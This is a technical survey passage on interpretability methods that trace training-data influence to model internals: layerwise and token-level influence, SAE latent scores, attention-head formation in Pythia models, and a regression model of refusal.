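An attention head might have a high score for "Rome" because it moves information from "Colosseum" to the last position. The model might have developed that head while learning from text about many other places and people. Training pages about Rome could affect the prediction mostly by teaching an MLP to associate the Colosseum with the city. Removing those pages might then change the prediction without changing the head.

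Training examples can also affect a prediction by making competing answers more likely. Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing text about some facts helped their model answer questions about others. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could make the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" instead of "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. Scoring the components that promote "Prague" would not show that the sentences about Warsaw had made that answer less likely.

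To find out which examples shaped a component, we need a separate influence calculation whose target is the component's own behaviour. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for attention heads that attend to the previous token. It measures that attention on random sequences, differentiates it with respect to the head's parameters, and uses a Hessian for those parameters. The calculation does not use the component score for "Rome".

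## Methods that attribute training-data influence to internal parts

Several methods combine influence functions with attribution to components. Some divide a training example's influence on a prediction among layers, tokens or SAE latents. Others estimate which training examples helped to form a given component.

### Influence by layer

Grosse and colleagues could divide their influence scores by layer with almost no extra work. EK-FAC, their approximation to the curvature, gives each layer $l$ its own block $G_l$ of the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the influence of example $m$ on the log-probability $f$ of a reply is a sum:

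$$\mathcal I(m) \approx -\sum_l \nabla_l f^{\top}\,(G_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_l \ell_m$$

Here $\nabla_l$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of layer $l$. The exact inverse would also contain terms that link pairs of layers, since changing one layer's weights affects the gradient in the others. Those terms can't be assigned to a single layer, so the influence separates into one term per layer only because EK-FAC drops them.

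Each term estimates how much the example would change the prediction by changing that layer's weights, which differs from how much the layer currently contributes to the prediction.

Grosse and colleagues averaged the terms for the 52-billion-parameter model over 50 predictions and the 500 most influential sequences for each. On average, influence was spread almost evenly over the lower, middle and upper layers, but single predictions differed. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic word problems, code and translation.

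They also ranked training sequences by the influence of a third of the layers at a time, choosing from the 10,000 sequences with the highest total influence. The middle third gave the most abstract matches. For example, the model completed the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". The top sequences for the lower and upper thirds both contained the name of the index. The top sequence for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending, but didn't mention the index.

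These results date from 2023. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP parameters and held the attention, embedding and normalisation parameters fixed, so the scores leave out any effect an example had on the attention heads. They also judged how abstract a match was by reading the texts. A direct test would be to train only the middle third of the layers on such a text and measure how the prediction changes.

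### Influence by training token

The gradient of the training loss is a sum over the positions of the training text as well as over layers, so Grosse and colleagues could split each layer's term by position. The resulting terms are easy to misread because each depends on the activations at its position, which include information from earlier tokens, and on the gradient there, which comes from predicting later ones. If attention heads gather the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive most of the influence. If the phrase "President George Washington" matters because the model learns to predict "George", the influence is at "President", where the model makes that prediction. Grosse and colleagues also found the signs of these terms hard to interpret.

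They therefore tried a more direct definition, which is how the influence of the whole text would change if one token counted slightly more. For a token that the model has to predict, they multiply its part of the loss by $1 + \epsilon$. For a token that the model reads, they multiply its embedding $x_t$ by $1 + \epsilon$. This multiplier is a gate, so the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{d\,\mathcal I(m)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathcal I(m)}{\partial x_t}$$

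This is a gradient-times-activation score, but it attributes the training example's influence instead of a logit, and it uses activations from the training text instead of the prompt.

The influence is itself a derivative with respect to the parameters, so the score is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the embedding. The order makes no difference to the result, but it makes a large difference to the computation. Let $v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, which we need to compute only once per prediction, so that $\mathcal I(m) = -v \cdot \nabla \ell_m$. If we differentiate with respect to the embedding first, we get the token's ordinary score for the training loss, $s_t = x_t \cdot \partial \ell_m/\partial x_t$. We then only need to know how $s_t$ changes as the parameters move along $v$:

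$$\frac{d\,\mathcal I(m)}{d\epsilon} \approx -\,\frac{s_t(\theta + \alpha v) - s_t(\theta)}{\alpha}$$

for a small number $\alpha$. If a token's score for the training loss falls from 0.300 to 0.298 with $\alpha = 0.01$, its score for the influence is 0.2. One backward pass at each of the two parameter settings covers every token in the text.

In one example, the prompt was "Water is composed of" and the most influential text contained the same sentence. The simple split by position highlighted "of". The input score was highest for "water" and the output score for "hydrogen", which makes more sense. But Grosse and colleagues were not satisfied with the input score, because they wanted the effect of erasing a token and could find no better definition of erasure than setting its embedding to zero, which has the usual problem of a zero baseline.

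### Scoring the latents of a training example

Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, do much the same for SAE latents. They want to trace a model's answers to medical questions back to fine-tuning examples and identify which features of those examples mattered.

1. Fine-tune a model on the task. Insert an SAE at an intermediate layer and train it without changing the model's weights. Later layers now receive the SAE's reconstruction of the activations.
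2. Hold fixed all parameters up to the SAE. A training example's latents $r$ are then a constant input to the upper part of the model, which has parameters $\theta_2$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on a test question with respect to $\theta_2$, and multiply it by the inverse Hessian for $\theta_2$ to get $v$.
4. Compute the gradient $g(r)$ of the training example's loss with respect to $\theta_2$. The example's influence on the test loss is $-v \cdot g(r)$.
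5. Differentiate this influence with respect to the latents and multiply by the latents:

$$\mathcal I_j = -\,r_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\big(v \cdot g(r)\big)$$

By this formula, a positive score means that the latent pushes the example towards raising the test loss. (The paper describes positive scores the other way round, so anyone using the method should check the sign.)

Yu and colleagues carry out step 5 by taking the dot product $v \cdot g(r)$ before differentiating. Since the dot product is a single number, one backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to all latents. Differentiating the whole vector $g$ first would take a separate pass for every latent, and each pass would produce a vector as long as $\theta_2$. For embeddings, Grosse and colleagues use the reverse order, differentiating with respect to the embedding first and then computing how that derivative changes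 along $v$. Both orders avoid a separate pass for every latent or token. For one training example and one test question, taking the dot product first cut the time from about 40 seconds to 2.2 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and from about 60 seconds to 4.4 in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion.

Suppose the upper part of the model computes $p = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2$ with parameters $w = (1, 1)$, and the training loss is $\tfrac12(p - 4)^2$. A training example with latents $r = (1, 2)$ gives $p = 3$ and $g = (p - 4)\,r = (-1, -2)$. With $v = (2, -0.5)$, the example's influence on the test loss is $-v \cdot g = 1$.

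The derivatives of $v \cdot g$ are −1 for $r_1$ and 1.5 for $r_2$, which gives scores of 1 and −3. The scores add up to −2, although the influence is 1. Setting $r_1$ to zero would lower the influence by 3, and setting $r_2$ to zero would raise it by 5, so both scores have the right sign but are too small in magnitude. Both mismatches are familiar from gradient-times-activation scores. They arise here even though the model is linear, because $g$ multiplies the latents by the model's error, which also depends on the latents.

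Yu and colleagues use integrated gradients to justify multiplying by $r_j$. Averaging the derivative along a straight path from zero to $r$ gives scores of 4.5 and −3.5 in the example, which do add up to 1. To save computation, they use only the derivative at the end of the path, so their scores lose this property.

Freezing the lower layers is also a limitation, because the scores leave out the example's effect on those layers. The researchers place the SAE between a quarter and three quarters of the way up the model, so the method may miss much of the influence if it is spread as evenly over the layers of these models as Grosse and colleagues found in theirs.

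The paper's main argument for using latents is less convincing than its computation. Yu and colleagues argue that scores for single tokens are unreliable because influence functions assume independent tokens, while tokens in a text are strongly correlated. But the influence formula treats the whole text as one example and needs no assumption about its tokens. The score also splits exactly into one term per position. Correlation affects how we interpret these terms, because a position's term doesn't measure what would happen without that token.

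SAE latents are less correlated than ordinary activations. In the Llama model, almost 99 percent of pairs of latents had a correlation below 0.1, compared with 2 percent of pairs of entries in the activation just before the SAE. However, latents that are nearly always zero tend to have low correlations anyway, and the researchers acknowledge that low correlation does not make latents causally independent.

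### What removing the latents tests

Yu and colleagues tested the scores on multiple-choice questions about elementary science (OpenBookQA) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). For each test question, they kept the 1 to 10 percent of training examples whose gradients were most similar to the question's, and averaged each latent's scores over those examples. They then set either the top latents or all the others to zero while the model answered the question.

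In both models and on both sets of questions, removing the top latents damaged the answers more than removing the most active latents, the most frequently active ones or a random selection. Keeping only the top latents also preserved more of the original answers. In the Llama model on the science questions, removing 10 latents changed 38 percent of the answers, and removing 100 changed 96 percent. With the SAE three layers higher, removing 100 changed only 66 percent.

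This is good evidence that the top latents matter for the test question. But none of the three alternative rankings uses a gradient. A plain gradient-times-activation score estimates the effect of this same intervention and needs only one backward pass on the test question, with no training examples or inverse Hessian. Shu and colleagues had already found that such scores identify important latents much better than activation size does. The tests therefore don't show that the influence calculation ranks latents any better than this simpler score would.

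They also provide little evidence about the influence of training data. The scores describe latents on the training examples, but the researchers removed latents on the test question and never retrained the model. A latent could pass the test because it matters for questions of this type, even if the method had picked the wrong training examples.

The case studies look plausible. For a question about why the Earth's rotation makes Orion appear to move, the most influential example was a question about why stars appear to move across the sky, though a keyword search would probably have found it too. Yu and colleagues did not compare their method with other methods of attributing predictions to data, arguing that those work on whole examples rather than latents.

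The inverse Hessian is another weak point because the Hessian is estimated from a batch of only eight examples. With four or fewer, the estimated curvature was sometimes negative, and many scores fell to almost zero.

### Tracing how an attention head formed

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (MDA) makes the component itself the target. Let $f_h$ measure how well attention head $h$ does its job, and let $\theta_h$ be the head's own parameters. The influence of example $m$ on the head is

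$$\mathcal I_h(m) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f_h^{\top}\, H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} \ell_m$$

where EK-FAC approximates the Hessian $H_h$ for the head's parameters alone. A positive score means that extra weight on the example would make the head better at its job.

Most of the experiments concern induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head finds the earlier "A" and raises the logit of "B". To measure this, the researchers repeat blocks of random tokens and, at each position, take the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding column of the token that followed the current token last time. This is direct logit attribution without the final normalisation, so the method estimates which training examples raise a component score.

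The researchers trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and identified the stretch of training in which an induction head formed. In the smallest model, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999. They scored all roughly one million sequences from that stretch, then trained again with the same random seed and order of examples. In some runs they skipped the gradients of the highest-scoring examples, roughly a tenth of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of those examples.

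Skipping the examples slowed the formation of the head, and repeating them sped it up. Skipping or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. As a further check on the smallest model, the researchers set the induction head's output to zero and measured the drop in the correct token's logit. The drop followed the same pattern across the runs.

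Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings of repeated characters. The method appears to find more than repetition, because the head formed more slowly when the researchers inserted other texts with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, matched for source and entropy, than when they inserted the examples chosen by influence.

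The models with skipped or repeated examples eventually reached similar induction scores. Even when the researchers skipped 95 percent of the examples in the smallest model's critical stretch, the head still made progress. The influence scores therefore identify examples that speed up a head's formation but aren't necessary for it. An example can have a large influence on a model at step 1,500 and almost none on the finished model, so which data we credit for a head depends on the training step at which we measure influence.

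The retraining results suggest that, at least in small models, the formula can produce a useful ranking even while a new circuit is forming. Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss such changes. The researchers also computed scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those would have taken too much computation.

Restricting the calculation to the head's own parameters leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and a training example that improves only the earlier head gets no credit for the induction head. The restriction is deliberate, because adding up influence along the whole path would mix the formation of the two heads. A single head can also be a poor stand-in for the ability. In the largest Pythia model, some induction heads weakened after the data changed while others grew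 stronger.

The same interventions also affected the models' in-context learning, which is their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. This ability improved when induction heads formed faster and worsened when they formed more slowly. This supports the view that the heads help produce the ability, though repetitive data might affect both independently.

### Tracing a refusal policy

MDA requires researchers to know which component they are interested in, and for broader behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, they often don't. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead model refusal with a linear regression and use that as the target. The regression predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from 75 SAE latents in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they take one gradient step, measure how the latents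 and the log-probability change on a set of prompts, and calculate how the regression coefficients would change. The method doesn't use an inverse Hessian for the model's parameters, so the result is closer to a gradient dot product than to an influence function.

The method can reveal side effects. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog shifted the coefficient for violent scenes towards refusal, as hoped, but also shifted a coefficient for questions about religious and ethnic groups. However, the regression is only a rough description of the model. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 64 to 70 percent of prompts, compared with 50 to 68 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

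Habibi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model without the examples that seemed to affect the wrong latents. Fine-tuning on the full set had lowered accuracy on 200 prompts from 85 percent to 79.5 percent. Accuracy was 80 percent when the flagged examples were removed automatically and 84 percent when people reviewed them before removal. The researchers did not remove an equal number of random examples for comparison, so the gains could come from a smaller or differently balanced training set.

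### What each method differentiates and how researchers tested it

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace features to parts of the training signal instead of to single examples. They wanted to know why models represent information that doesn't help with the next token. They define a feature as a direction in the residual stream at one layer and position, and split the gradient at each training step by the route it takes. One part comes from predicting the next token at that position. Another comes from later positions that attend to it. The rest bypasses the feature's activation, but still affects the feature because all positions share the same weights. They measure how far each part moves the feature towards its value in the finished model, and add up the results over training.

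Rofin and colleagues measured three contributions to what a small transformer learned when trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that did not affect the next legal move, the contribution from immediate prediction was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two were positive. The model had learned about those squares because they would matter later, or because similar squares mattered at other positions. Measuring this required repeating the whole training run.

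| Method | Derivative | What stays fixed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by layer and position | Reply's log-probability and training loss, by MLP parameters | All other parameters | Reading the top texts |
| Rescaled embeddings | Influence, by the size of a training token's embedding | All other parameters | Reading the highlighted words |
| Latent scores | Influence, by the latents of a training example | Parameters up to the SAE | Removing latents on the test question |
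| MDA | Head's function and training loss, by the head's parameters | Parameters outside the head | Retraining, with random controls |
| Refusal policy | Regression coefficients, by changes in latents and log-probability | SAE and choice of latents | Retraining, without random controls |
| Gradient routes | Gap to the finished feature, along each part of a training step | Random seed and order of examples | Training with some routes blocked |

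The latent scores of Yu and colleagues could also be tested by retraining. One could repeat the fine-tuning of the upper layers with the SAE in place, setting the highest-scoring latents to zero on the selected training examples, and then measure the loss on the test question. As a control, one could zero equally active latents with low scores. The science questions come with only about 5,000 training examples, so repeating this with several random seeds would be feasible.
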